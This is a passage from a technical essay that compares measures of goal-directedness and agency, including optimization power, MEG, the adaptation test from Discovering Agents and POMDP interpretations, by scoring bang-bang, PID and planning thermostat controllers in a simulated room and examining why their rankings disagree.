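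MEG gives all of these a score of zero. If no action changes the average utility, the only model policy is random guessing, which is also the baseline, so the model can't do better than the baseline. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but add that the score then shows only that every behaviour is equally goal-directed, not that none is. The disagreement seems to be about what zero means. If MEG measures evidence, zero is the right score for a disconnected thermostat, since its signals can't show whether it was built to hold the setpoint.

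Their third case is a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. For a known goal, the score is zero however one sets up the model, because the two routes have equal utility. They think the verdict depends on the setup, since the routes could count as different states with the same utility, but the setup matters only if the observer searches over goals that can refer to the route.

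These cases illustrate a fair complaint that MEG mixes up what a system is trying to do with what it can do. Everitt and colleagues try to separate the two by comparing a system's actual performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. Random performance scores 0 and full use scores 1. On a linear scale between them, the timid controller scores 0.4, since it raises average utility from −1.67 to −1 when 0 was possible. If its highest level is broken, it is already doing as well as it can and scores 1. MEG can also allow for the broken level if the observer removes it from the list of actions. The middle level is then the better of the two left, and the controller gets the full score of 0.69. Both methods require finding out what the controller can do before scoring it.

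The objection about granularity is harder to answer. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a thermostat might aim to hold the room at 20 °C or to hold its own sensor at 20 °C. MEG measures how well a goal predicts the thermostat's actions, so it gives these two goals identical scores until something makes their predictions differ, such as a lamp placed next to the sensor. A new test can separate any particular pair of goals, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

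Their last example has two mice that smell the same cheese. Each mouse's decision depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop, but MEG assumes there are none. They argue that handling such cases properly requires game theory, which quickly becomes impractical to compute.

Two thermostats in one room, one running a heater and the other an air conditioner, also affect each other, but through the temperature and one step later. Their diagram has no loop when each time step is drawn separately. An observer scoring the heater's thermostat can treat the air conditioner's as part of the room, because its rule won't change in response. This approach would fail for two planners that each tried to predict the other's next move.

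## Comparing the rankings

The table compares the scores of all six controllers. The columns for constant and alternating pushes show errors in degrees, so lower is better. In the other numerical columns, higher is better. An asterisk marks a cell that would change if the observer made another reasonable choice.

| Controller | Optimization power (bits) | Frozen comparison, long run (bits) | Frozen comparison, one step after a push (bits) | Error under a constant push of 0.5 | Swing under an alternating push | Agent or device? | MEG (nats per step) |
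|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.53 | device* | 0.86 |
| Bang-bang | about 1.86 | about 0.93 | −0.8 or 1.9* | between −0.5 and 1.5 | 1.05 | probability of agent from 0.40 to almost 1* | about 1.99* |
| P | 1.91 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.67 | device* | 2.13 |
| PI | 1.89 | 0.97 | 1.17 | 0 | 0.69 | device* | 2.07 |
| Planner | 2.11 | 1.20 | ∞ | 0.5 | 1.00 | agent* | 5.30* |
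| Planner with a perfect forecast | ∞* | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | 0 | agent, if the observer records the forecast* | 5.30* |

Optimization power is calculated for the median error, with the heater's steady output as the baseline. MEG is calculated for the goal of keeping the squared error small, with a heater that has 201 settings. Except in the bang-bang row, the agent-or-device verdicts are based on holding the setpoint as the only candidate goal and the million PID rules as the rival descriptions. On that basis, the planner counts as an agent by 13.8 nats, because its actions can be predicted from the goal without specifying three weights. The planner with a perfect forecast gets the highest possible MEG score because it always picks the best setting, given what it knows.

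Leaving out that last controller, which comes first or ties for first in every numerical column, the orders are as follows.

- Optimization power, the long-run frozen comparison and MEG: planner, P, PI, bang-bang, off.
- One step after a push: planner, PI, P, off. The bang-bang controller comes second if opposite effects cancel in the average and last if they don't.
- Constant push, by largest error: PI, planner, P, bang-bang, off.
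- Alternating push: off, P, PI, planner, bang-bang.
- Agent-or-device inference: no order until the observer has fixed the lists of goals and rules.

### Why three measures agree

The agreement between optimization power, the long-run frozen comparison and MEG is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three measures were almost bound to give the same order in this room. When the pushes are random and independent, all three scores can be calculated from the variance of the temperature. A smaller variance means a smaller median error, a narrower spread and a higher average utility, and known-goal MEG depends only on average utility.

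However, the gaps between controllers differ between optimization power and MEG. By optimization power, P, PI and bang-bang are within 0.05 bits of each other, and the planner is only 0.2 bits ahead of P. By MEG, the planner's score is 2.5 times P's, because MEG gives a large bonus for choosing exactly the best setting, and only the planners do that.

This also makes it a bad idea to average the columns into an overall score, which would count variance three times. Some recent work on agency avoids single scores. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a profile of separate signatures. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* rates systems feature by feature. It gives the thermostat partial credit for feedback, because the thermostat senses the effect of its own switching, but no credit for weighing up the significance of a situation.

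### Results, responses and predictability

Most of the other disagreements arise because the measures count different things.

Optimization power measures results, so only the baseline distinguishes a controller that reacts to disturbances from a room that would have been comfortable anyway. Even the heater that ignores its sensor therefore gets 1 bit.

The frozen-controller comparison and the disturbance tests both measure how controllers respond to change. They rank the controllers differently because a controller's response depends on the kind of change. PI's running total works well against a constant push, while the planner's strong correction works well against independent pushes but backfires against alternating ones.

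Agent-or-device inference and MEG measure how well a goal predicts actions. A controller can get good results with actions that the goal predicts badly, as P does. Unlike agent-or-device inference, MEG gives P partial credit for actions close to the predicted ones.

The reverse can also happen. With a two-setting heater, the bang-bang controller gets the highest possible MEG score, 0.69 nats, as would a planner. Both therefore score 100% of the maximum, while the P controller with its 201 settings scores 40%. A weaker P controller, with a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.4, scores 24%. Reporting MEG as a percentage therefore ranks the crude bang-bang controller level with a planner and far above a P controller that holds the room temperature more steadily. In nats, the P controller scores higher than the bang-bang controller, 2.13 to 0.69.

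### Which reversals are real

One way to sort the reversals is by whether the same record of behaviour can produce both rankings. If it can, the reversal comes from the observer's choices. If someone has to do something different to the room to get the second ranking, the reversal reflects a real difference between the controllers.

| Reversal | What has to change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PI beats the planner under a constant push and loses under random ones | The disturbance | Real difference |
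| Doing nothing beats the planner under an alternating push | The disturbance | Real difference |
| PI is ahead of P for three steps after a push, then behind | Nothing in the room, only the moment reported | Real difference, but the observer picks the winner |
| Bang-bang is second or last after a small push | How one averages | Observer's choice |
| Bang-bang is probably a device or almost certainly an agent | The list of device rules | Observer's choice |
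| P is a device by about 350 nats, or an agent by 9 | Whether a goal may include the cost of heating | Observer's choice |
| Bang-bang is level with the planner by MEG, or far behind | The list of heater settings | Either |

The last row is "either" because the answer depends on the heater's hardware. If the heater has a continuous valve and the thermostat uses only its two extremes, a low score reflects something the thermostat fails to do. If the heater has only an on/off switch, the observer was wrong to list 201 settings.

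PI and P change order between rankings, which shows that the controllers can't always be sorted cleanly. Their responses do differ, but the order reverses only when someone reduces each response to one number.

The agent-or-device column has the most reversals caused by changing the observer's assumptions. Orseau and colleagues published one from their gridworld tests, in which a path's classification changed from device to agent once agents were allowed to switch goals.

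This measure can show a huge gap between P and the planner or none, depending on the list of goals. If the only goal is holding the setpoint, P is overwhelmingly a device and the planner is an agent. If the list instead contains 100 possible penalties on heating, including zero, each controller is an agent by 9.2 nats when compared with the PID rules. Each ties exactly when compared with a list of only P rules, which includes the planner's rule.

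### Is the score a property of the controller?

Abel and colleagues argue that such reversals are unavoidable. They start from a four-part definition of agency, based largely on work by Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each part requires a prior choice.

1. The boundary can go in more than one place. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.
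2. Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes.
3. Every system with outputs fits some goal. A rock might have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A reward of zero for everything also fits any behaviour at all, so the observer needs some principle for excluding goals that mean nothing.
4. A fixed rule from inputs to outputs can count as adaptive, because the output changes, or as unadaptive, because the rule doesn't.

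A system has agency only if it meets all four conditions, so whether we judge it to have agency depends on all four choices. Together, these choices make up a reference frame.

The table supports this, though only to a limited extent. Each of its entries requires a boundary, a target and some standard of comparison. The choice of variables alone can have a large effect on the scores. Suppose an observer using MEG lists the coming push among the things a controller could have known, even though only the planner with a perfect forecast uses it. The best action becomes −0.9x − d, and the ordinary planner now misses it by d at every step. Its average log loss is 1.42 + 2.30 = 3.72 nats, so its score falls from 5.30 to 5.30 − 3.72 = 1.58. The P controller's score falls only to 1.44. The planner's lead over P shrinks from 3.17 nats to 0.14, although both controllers behave exactly as before.

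But Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, and the table supports that claim less well. Some choices don't affect the order. For example, changing the baseline for optimization power alters every score but no controller's position. Other comparisons hold for a very wide range of goals. Under independent pushes, the errors of P and the planner both follow bell curves centred on the setpoint, and the planner's is narrower. The planner is therefore more likely to be within any given distance of the setpoint, so anyone who prefers smaller errors to larger ones should prefer it, whatever their exact utility function. Other choices have a right answer, such as whether the heater has two settings.

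Abel and colleagues allow for this. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, do not formally define a frame, and say it is unclear which principles for choosing one are defensible. One possible principle they mention is to choose the frame that predicts or explains best.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not an objective feature of the system. But a frame-dependent property can still be objective. A car's speed depends on what it is measured against, but its speed relative to the road is a fact that a radar gun can measure. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, take a similar position on agency. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters. Once someone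 has specified the problem and the system's physical dynamics, one can in principle check whether the system's internal states behave like beliefs about the hidden facts, and whether it acts optimally on them. The observer chooses the problem but doesn't determine the result of the check. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, likewise says that the chosen outputs and time horizons are part of specifying the system at a given scale, not an arbitrary observer effect added afterwards.

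The alternative proposed with the objection also depends on the observer's choices. It sorts systems into three classes by how they process information, and only systems in the third, whose rules change with their own activity, could be agents. In the lowest class, the output is the input multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on the input. P and the planner both fit that equation. The bang-bang controller applies a threshold, which discards information about how warm the room is, so it belongs in the middle class, as does PI. The scheme is meant to avoid relying on behaviour, yet it ranks the planner below the bang-bang thermostat unless the observer also counts the calculation inside the planner. The paper lists on/off thermostats in the lowest class and bang-bang thermostats in the middle one, although these are usually two names for the same device. Its simulated thermostat switches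 on a fixed timetable, regardless of its input.

The frame-dependence objection is much stronger against the agent-or-device column. The bang-bang controller's probability of being an agent goes from 0.40 to almost 1 when only the lists change and the thermostat, the room and the record stay the same. The unqualified verdict "this thermostat is probably an agent" is therefore not a fact about the thermostat in the way that the measurement "the planner halves the error that P leaves under a constant push" is a fact about the planner and P.

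### Is the expected order a fair standard?

Three columns rank bang-bang, PID and the planner in the order most people would expect, but this does not show that those measures are the right ones.

The two lowest-ranked controllers have very similar variances, about 1.44 for bang-bang and 1.38 for PI. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors) would take nearly 9,000 independent readings from each. At 23 minutes a step, that is about 140 days, and longer in practice because successive readings are correlated.

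The margin also depends on tuning. A P controller with a weight below about 0.35 holds the room less steadily than the bang-bang controller does. Raising the weight to 0.9 turns it into the planner. The planner that expects every push to repeat is a PI controller, and it does worse than the bang-bang controller when pushes are independent. "Bang-bang", "PID" and "planner" are therefore not three levels of one quantity, and some PID controllers are also planners.

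PID control can also rank higher when it is described differently. Predictive coding is a theory of the brain in which perception and action both reduce prediction errors. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review, reports a proof that PID control is a special case of it. Anyone who counts predictive coding as a sophisticated, goal-directed process would then have to count an ordinary industrial controller as one too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses an about equally generous definition of goal-directedness, which requires only that maximising some objective is a good approximation to the system's behaviour, whether someone specified that objective or it emerged by itself. The P controller meets this definition because its behaviour exactly optimises a mixture of temperature error and heating cost.

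The expected order probably comes largely from engineering, where planners often outperform simpler controllers. Schilt and colleagues cite a field study of a residential building in which predictive control used 26% to 49% less energy for heating and cooling than a thermostat with a dead band. But such comparisons measure comfort and energy use, and they are made in buildings with delays and useful forecasts, both of which the test room lacks.

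A planner doesn't always rank first, even on energy use. *Deadline-Aware, Energy-Efficient Control of Domestic Immersion Hot Water Heater* (2026) compares three controllers that heat a tank of water to a target temperature by a deadline. One is bang-bang, one searches through simulated futures at each step, and one follows a policy that it learned in advance by trial and error and does no searching when it runs. With targets from 40 to 80 °C and 60 steps to reach them, the learned policy used the least energy, followed by the search and then bang-bang. The search sometimes overshot because its simulated futures were partly random.

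A better standard would use cases where the right answer has a clear justification. For example, a heater that ignores its sensor should score zero for control. Crossing a controller's wires should lower its score, and switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit should leave the score unchanged.

| Test | Optimization power | Frozen comparison | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the sensor scores zero | No, 1.00 bit | Yes | No, 0.86 nats in the test room |
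| Crossed wires lower the score | Yes, to zero as the temperature runs away | Yes, P falls to −0.53 bits per step | Only with the sign correction |
| Changing units has no effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The frozen comparison does best on these tests, at least for the linear controllers, partly because the tests are about control, which is what it measures. Someone more interested in whether a goal explains a system's choices would want other tests, such as one of whether the measure excludes goals that merely restate the system's rule.

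### Published comparisons

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) is the closest published study to this comparison. It concerns autonomy, which is roughly how far a system determines its own states and actions. Albantakis evolved small neural networks, with at most four internal units, to follow a path across a grid by reading turn signals. Each signal always meant the same turn in the easiest version of the task, but the meanings changed from trial to trial in the two harder versions, so remembering them helped. Each version had 50 evolutionary runs, and 97 of the 150 resulting networks completed every training path.

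The measures disagreed even though all 97 networks performed the task successfully. One measure of autonomy, calculated from recorded activity, was close to 0 bits for the easy version of the task and about 1 bit for the harder ones, and it hardly varied among networks evolved for the same version. When Albantakis calculated a variant of this measure by setting the inputs artificially instead of recording them, the scores varied widely within each task version. Perturbing the networks also reversed the order of the three task versions on a measure of how complex the networks' activity was. The share of each action that came from a network's internal units didn't correlate with any of the other autonomy measures.

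The reversal under perturbation is a real difference by the test used above, since it took a new experiment to find. PI and the planner similarly swap ranks when the disturbance changes. An earlier study, *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), also applied several kinds of analysis to one set of simulated agents. Some of its measures followed the difficulty of the three tasks, while its analysis of the direct causes of the agents' actions mainly showed a difference between the two harder tasks. Neither study shows whether the test room's rankings would hold elsewhere, but both suggest that such disagreements aren't limited to thermostats.

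### A checklist for reporting a score

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* accepts that these measures can be useful if people state the modelling assumptions prominently and use the measures only where those assumptions fit. For a controller, that means reporting the following.

- The boundary, everything the controller can observe, and every action it can take.
- The goal, or the full list of candidate goals, and whether a goal may refer to the controller's own actions.
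- The baseline or rival descriptions, and the highest possible score. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* builds both ends of the scale into its definition, so a score above 1 warns that the evaluator has misjudged what the system can do.
- The kinds and sizes of disturbance, their weights, and the starting state. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different MEG scores if an early difference leads them into different situations.
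- The time window, the number of readings, and the precision of the sensor.
- The score of something that exercises no control. Tsiokos measures how much difference a system's choices can make to its surroundings, and finds that a fixed schedule scores 1 bit if the observer mistakes it for a choice and 0 bits otherwise. A heater on a timer would be a good check of this kind.
- The result of changing at least one debatable choice, and whether the order changed.

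A full report of the planner's optimization power might read: "The planner scores 2.11 bits for its median error in the long run, under independent pushes with variance 1. The baseline is a heater at steady output, which scores 1.00, and the scale has no upper limit. The boundary is the rule that turns an exact temperature reading into a heater setting of any size, and the goal is a small error in either direction. With a coin-toss baseline, the planner scores 2.60 and the order of the controllers is the same. Under an alternating push, the planner does worse than the steady heater."

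## Telling a planner from a controller that behaves the same way

Without a forecast, the test room's planner always chooses u = −0.9x, the same rule as a P controller with a weight of 0.9. The two devices run the heater identically under any disturbance, so they get the same result on all five measures, and watching them for longer can't distinguish them. But only the planner contains a description of the room, which ought to matter when the room changes.

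### Storing a planner as a table

Heater limits and forecasts make planning harder, but a simpler device can still copy the planner's actions. In *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002) study model predictive control (MPC) for linear systems with a quadratic cost and limits on the actions and states. They show that the best action is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the state, meaning that the possible states divide into regions, each with a single linear rule for the best action. In their approach, which engineers call explicit MPC, an algorithm works out all the regions and rules in advance, so the running controller only has to find the region containing the current state and apply its rule.

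The explicit version of MPC is meant to run faster. An earlier conference paper on the method, *The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*, describes the computation needed while the controller runs as MPC's main limitation. The explicit version keeps MPC's stability and performance but makes it practical for small or fast devices.

In the test room, limiting the heater to one unit gives a table with three rules. The planner cools at full power if the room is more than 1.11 degrees too warm, heats at full power if it is more than 1.11 degrees too cold, and uses −0.9x in between.

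A table can also act on a forecast. Suppose the room is at its setpoint, with no push at this step and a cold push of size f at the next. If the planner warms the room by h degrees now and then heats at full power, the first error is h and the second is 0.9h + 1 − f. The sum of their squares, h² + (0.9h + 1 − f)², is smallest when h = 0.50(f − 1), which leads to three rules.

| Size of the coming cold push, f | Heating now |
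|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 0 |
| Between 1 and 3 | 0.50(f − 1) |
| More than 3 | 1 |

This table heats the room before a cold spell, as a planner would, but it makes no predictions while it runs, because all the predicting happened before it was installed.

Tables for realistic planners can be enormous. Each plan for the Zurich house contained 72 heating powers, each of which could be at its minimum, at its maximum or in between, giving 3⁷², or about 2 × 10³⁴, combinations. With a quadratic cost, each combination needs at most one linear rule. Most combinations would never occur, but the rules for the rest could still take too much memory to store. In practice, a small device that copes well with many different forecasts is therefore probably planning. This argument rests on limited memory and computing power, which none of the five measures includes.

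### Which rules are optimal for some cost

One can also start from a control law and look for its goal. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed this as the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find every performance measure for which a given control law is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with one control variable, fixed linear control laws and quadratic costs.

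The test room is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the cost is x² + ru², where r is the penalty on heating and cooling. The calculation that gave r = 2.27 for the P controller works for any rule u = −kx. If φ = 0.9 − k is the fraction of the error that remains after one step, the rule is optimal when

r = φ / (k(1 − 0.9φ)).

A weak controller with k = 0.1 needs a penalty of 28.6, and one with k = 0.9 needs none. Above 0.9 the formula gives a negative penalty, which would mean rewarding the controller for using the heater. For example, k = 1.2 turns an error of 1 degree into −0.3 degrees. Since k = 0.9 would remove the error with less cooling, no sensible cost function of this form makes 1.2 the best choice.

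This upper limit exists because the controller acts in discrete steps. If it could adjust the heater continuously, the correction would shrink along with the error and never overshoot, so every positive k would be optimal for some positive penalty. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* gives a general criterion for discrete steps and discusses how they differ from continuous time.

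Kalman's question can therefore exclude some controllers only if the form of the cost is restricted. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) show that, in continuous time, every linear rule without memory is optimal for some quadratic cost if the cost may include the product of the state and the control. In the test room, one such cost is (u + kx)². The rule u = −kx always makes this cost zero, even when k is negative and the controller heats a warm room. This cost just restates the rule as a goal, like the goals Armstrong and Mindermann constructed. Kreindler and Jameson's result extends to controllers with memory, such as PI, if the cost may also include the control's rate of change.

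A score based only on behaviour can't distinguish a planner from a lookup table of the planner's answers. It also can't distinguish a controller that optimises an objective function from one whose fixed rule happens to be optimal for that function.

### Reversing the heater

The adaptation test in *Discovering Agents* checks whether a device would act differently if its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues introduce it with the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A mouse that goes right because it knows the cheese is usually there would go left if it learned that someone had moved the cheese.

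In the test room, we can rewire the heater so that a signal for heat cools the room and a signal for cooling warms it. The room then follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) − u(t) + d(t), and the best rule becomes u = +0.9x. The table shows what each device does when its heater has no power limit.

| Device | Rule before | Rule after | Effect on the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang-bang thermostat | Cool when warm, heat when cold | Same | Settles about 10 degrees from the setpoint |
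| PI | −0.4x − 0.1S | Same | Error grows by about 57% a step |
| Stored table, or P with a weight of 0.9 | −0.9x | Same | Error grows by 80% a step |
| Planner with its old model | −0.9x | Same | Error grows by 80% a step |
| Planner with a corrected model | −0.9x | +0.9x | Variance of 1, as before |

The PI controller's output changes a lot as its running total builds up, but its rule doesn't change, and the running total makes the problem worse. A full PID controller would have the same problem, because the weight on its D term is fixed too.

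Only the planner with the corrected model passes. Correcting the model takes less knowledge than reprogramming the P controller, although changing +1 to −1 in the model is as small an edit as changing 0.9 to −0.9 in the controller. Whoever corrects the model only has to know what happened to the heater, because the planner then computes the new rule, which someone editing the P controller would have to work out first. The planner would also compute a new rule for a weaker heater or a draughtier room.

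A planner could also discover the change without being told. Suppose it considers two models, one with a normal heater and one with a reversed heater, and the room is 2 degrees too warm. It sets u = −1.8, which should bring the next error to 0 on average if the heater is normal and to 3.6 if it is reversed. Since the pushes have a variance of 1, this step gives an average of 3.6²/2 = 6.5 nats of evidence for the true model, or odds of about 650 to 1. Kenton and colleagues allow for this kind of learning in a repeated version of the test, where the experimenter applies the change in every trial and compares the rules only after learning has settled.

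A device must do more than change its behaviour to pass, because a warning lamp wired to light up whenever the heater is reversed does that too. The second part of the test therefore disconnects the device's output from everything downstream. The lamp would still light up when the heater is reversed, because its response never depended on the effects of lighting up. A planner's choice of rule should stop depending on the wiring, since every rule leads to the same result when the heater does nothing.

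A similar cut, this time between temperature and comfort, can help show which of the two is the planner's goal. Comparing their MEG values could not show this. Suppose the planner learns that the occupants have gone away, so temperature no longer affects anyone's comfort. If the planner still changes its rule when the heater is reversed, temperature matters to it in its own right. If it doesn't, temperature was only a means to comfort.

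These conclusions rest on strong assumptions. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right agents and goals only if every agent responds optimally to every change and the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. A large enough lookup table can also pass any fixed set of tests. A table with one set of entries for a normal heater and another for a reversed one adapts as well as the planner until someone makes a change the table doesn't cover.

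### Whether the designer counts

In *Discovering Agents*, whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether its designers are part of the system. The same is true of explicit MPC. The stored table alone fails the test, but the table together with Bemporad's algorithm passes, because running the algorithm on the altered heater would produce a different table. *Discovering Agents* treats reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error, in a similar way. It counts the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, which would change only with retraining.

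They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But it makes the test much less useful for ranking controllers, because everything in the test room passes if designers count. An engineer who knew about the altered heater would have reversed the weights in P and PI, and would even have chosen a different steady output for the heater that ignores its sensor. Also, if someone typed in the planner's table at random and got it right by luck, that table would fail, even though an identical one produced by the algorithm would pass.

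The boundary between a planner and a controller with a stored table isn't sharp either. A planner recalculates at every step, while an engineer might recompute the controller's table once a year. Both devices eventually adapt, so reporting how long a device takes to adapt, and who does the work, seems more informative than reporting a pass or a fail.

### What counts as a mechanism

MacDermott and colleagues object that the test depends on how someone labels the variables. The test separates ordinary variables, such as the temperature, from mechanism variables, which determine how the ordinary ones depend on each other. It finds an agent when one mechanism, the policy, responds to another. But the same causal model can often be written with or without mechanism variables. MacDermott and colleagues give a version of the mouse example without them, in which the test no longer finds an agent.

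The planner has the same problem. If the heater's wiring counts as a mechanism, the planner's rule changes from −0.9x to +0.9x, so it is an agent. If the wiring counts as an ordinary variable that the planner reads from a second sensor, the same device follows one fixed rule with two inputs, so it is not an agent. The repeated version of the test partly solves this by treating whatever stays fixed within a trial and varies only between trials as a mechanism, but someone still has to decide how long a trial lasts.

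MEG avoids the labels and gives a graded score instead of a yes or no. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying it to deliberately altered environments, which is easy to try on a heater with two settings. Suppose the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, the heater is equally likely to be normal or reversed, and the observer counts the wiring as information available to the controller. The ordinary thermostat moves the temperature in the right direction only half the time, so its score falls from 0.69 nats to zero. A planner that uses the wiring information is always right, so its score stays at 0.69 nats. MEG therefore separates the two devices without anyone having to call the wiring a mechanism, but it can't separate the planner from a lookup table with one page for each kind of wiring.

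### Classes of information processing

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, by Kagan, Earp and colleagues, classifies systems by how they process information. The three classes are, roughly, reactive systems, systems with memory but fixed rules, and self-modifying systems. Belonging to the third class is necessary for agency, but not sufficient.

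The paper puts the thermostat in two classes, as "on/off" in the first and as "bang-bang" in the second, and neither fits well. The thermostat's threshold rules out the first class. The second is a poor fit because a thermostat without a dead band has no memory. Adding a dead band would put it clearly in the second class.

The planner also passes the adaptation test when an engineer corrects its model, but it stays in the first and lowest class. That class allows the factor that multiplies the input to vary over time, provided that the variation comes from outside, and the engineer's correction changes this factor from −0.9 to +0.9. Only a planner that learns of the reversal from the results of its own actions reaches the third class.

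Kagan and colleagues argue that behaviour can mislead and that one should examine the mechanisms behind it, but their own demonstrations use records of inputs and outputs. They slid a window along each record and fitted a straight line relating output to input within it. The slope stayed constant for a simulated thermostat and settled for a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past, but it kept changing for a memristor with added self-adjustment. The slope would be −0.9 throughout for the test room's planner, the P controller with the same weight, and the stored table.

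### Reading beliefs into a controller

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* does require access to the inside of the device. Biehl and Virgo's test has three steps.

1. Assign each internal state of the device a belief, meaning a probability distribution over facts that the device can't observe directly.
2. Check that whenever an input changes the internal state, the corresponding belief changes as Bayes' rule requires.
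3. Check that the device's output is always the best action given the belief and a stated goal.

The worked example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. The number can stand for the probability that a hidden switch is in the first of two positions. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above, which is the known best policy for that problem.

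A PI controller can pass. With a weight of 0.9 on the error and 1 on the running total, it acts like the planner that expects every push to repeat. We can interpret its internal state as the belief that the next push will equal the last one, give or take a random change. An exact temperature reading reveals the latest push, so the belief updates correctly, and the heater setting is the best one for keeping the next squared error small. (The formal definitions allow only finitely many outcomes in each belief, so the readings would need rounding.)

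This belief is false in the test room because the pushes there are independent. The controller still passes, because Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent only with each other and with the actions, not with the actual environment. They also ignore how the device came to exist, which *Discovering Agents* takes into account.

The planner and the P controller with a weight of 0.9 also pass if the belief is that the temperature equals the reading and that pushes average zero. The original P controller passes if the goal includes the heating penalty of 2.27. So even with access to internal states, the test only checks whether someone could interpret those states as beliefs, and a device can pass without doing any planning.

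McGregor and colleagues use behaviour alone and a simpler kind of goal, making some event happen at least once. This can mean attributing strange beliefs to a controller. Suppose a heater's only goal is to thaw a frozen pipe, and it has no sensor on the pipe. A first burst of heat thaws the pipe nine times in ten. The next setting matters only if the pipe is still frozen, so the best heater always does whatever would thaw a frozen pipe. One permissible interpretation is that the heater is certain the pipe is still frozen after the first burst, although the odds are nine to one against.

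McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the unique best one for some goal and environment. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the policy makes success permanently impossible, so no other policy has as high a chance of succeeding. They doubt that attributing a belief in such an environment to a real system would ever help to explain it, and they acknowledge that their framework cannot rank interpretations. They suspect that limits on memory and computation may provide a way to do so. That would fit the Zurich example, where the size of the table was the best reason to think that a device was planning.

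### Whether a good regulator needs a model

In 1970 Conant and Ashby argued that a controller must model a system to regulate it well. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem more carefully. Among all the regulators that minimize the entropy of the outcome, the simplest must be a "homomorphic image" of the system, which means roughly that its states are a simplified copy of the system's states. The original proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state.

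The definition of "model" here is very weak. A thermostat that heats whenever the room is cold and cools whenever it is warm meets it, because its action depends only on the room's state. *General agents contain world models* (2025) rejects this standard because a deterministic policy isn't meaningful evidence of a model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* replaces the simplified copy with beliefs that an observer attributes to the system, and accepts that the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain the many artificial systems that perform a task without an apparent model. An observer could attribute an unchanging belief even to the heater that ignores its sensor.

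*General agents contain world models* proves the stronger result that if an agent does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, one can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment from its policy alone.

Changing the goal does distinguish the planner from the P controller. If somebody raises the setpoint by 2 degrees, the planner uses u = 2 − 0.9x, and the room averages exactly 2 degrees above the old setpoint. The P controller with a weight of 0.9 uses u = 0.9(2 − x), and the room averages only 1.8 degrees above it. The planner's choices also reveal its model. It applies 2 units of heat when x = 0, so its model must predict that one unit warms the room by one degree. It applies 1.1 units when x = 1, so its model must predict that 0.9 of the existing warmth will remain.

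But a table containing the rule u = g − 0.9x for every target g would give the same answers, so it would also contain a model by the same standard. The theorem is about the information one can recover from a policy, and the table has that information even if it never predicts anything.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that earlier theorems of this kind give the agent a label for the current task or environment and extract the model by changing the label. The paper removes the label, so the agent has only its past observations and actions, and anything it knows about the environment must be in its memory.

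Suppose the heater is equally likely to be normal or reversed, and the controller gets no information about which. A rule u = −kx leaves a fraction 0.9 − k of each error with a normal heater and 0.9 + k with a reversed one. The temperature is stable in both cases only if k is between −0.1 and 0.1. With k = 0.05, the variance is 3.60 if the heater is normal and 10.26 if it is reversed, an average of 6.93. Leaving the heater alone (k = 0) gives an average of 5.26, the lowest for any k. To improve on that with a linear rule, the controller has to remember how the room responded to its earlier actions.
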